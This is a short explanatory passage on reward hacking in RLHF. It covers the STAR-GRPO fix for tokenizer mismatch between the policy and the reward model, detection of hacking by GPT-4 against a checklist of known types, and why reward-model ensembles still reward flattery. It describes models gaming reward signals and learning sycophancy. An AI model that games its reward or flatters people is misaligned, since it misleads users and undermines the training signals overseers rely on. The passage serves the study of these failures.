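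*STAR-GRPO* (2026) deals with a more specific fault. Language models handle text as numbered tokens, and two models may number them differently. If the numbers pass straight from the trained model to the reward model, the reward model scores different text from what a person would read. STAR turns the response back into text, removes invisible characters, converts the result into the reward model's own tokens and scores that. During training with STAR, this score rose from −4.2 to 6.9, while the score from the raw numbers rose only from −1.4 to −0.7. The paper calls the cleaned-up text "canonical", but the method is unrelated to STARC despite the similar names.

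These remedies work best on failures that someone has already noticed. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* evaluated its method by listing common kinds of hacking and having GPT-4 look for them in the responses. GPT-4's judgements agreed with people's more than 95% of the time, but a kind of hacking missing from the list could easily go uncounted. Ensembles have a similar weakness. They help when the reward models make different mistakes, because the disagreement shows something is wrong. But if annotators tend to prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, every model in the ensemble will learn that preference from the same data, and even the lowest of their scores will reward flattery.
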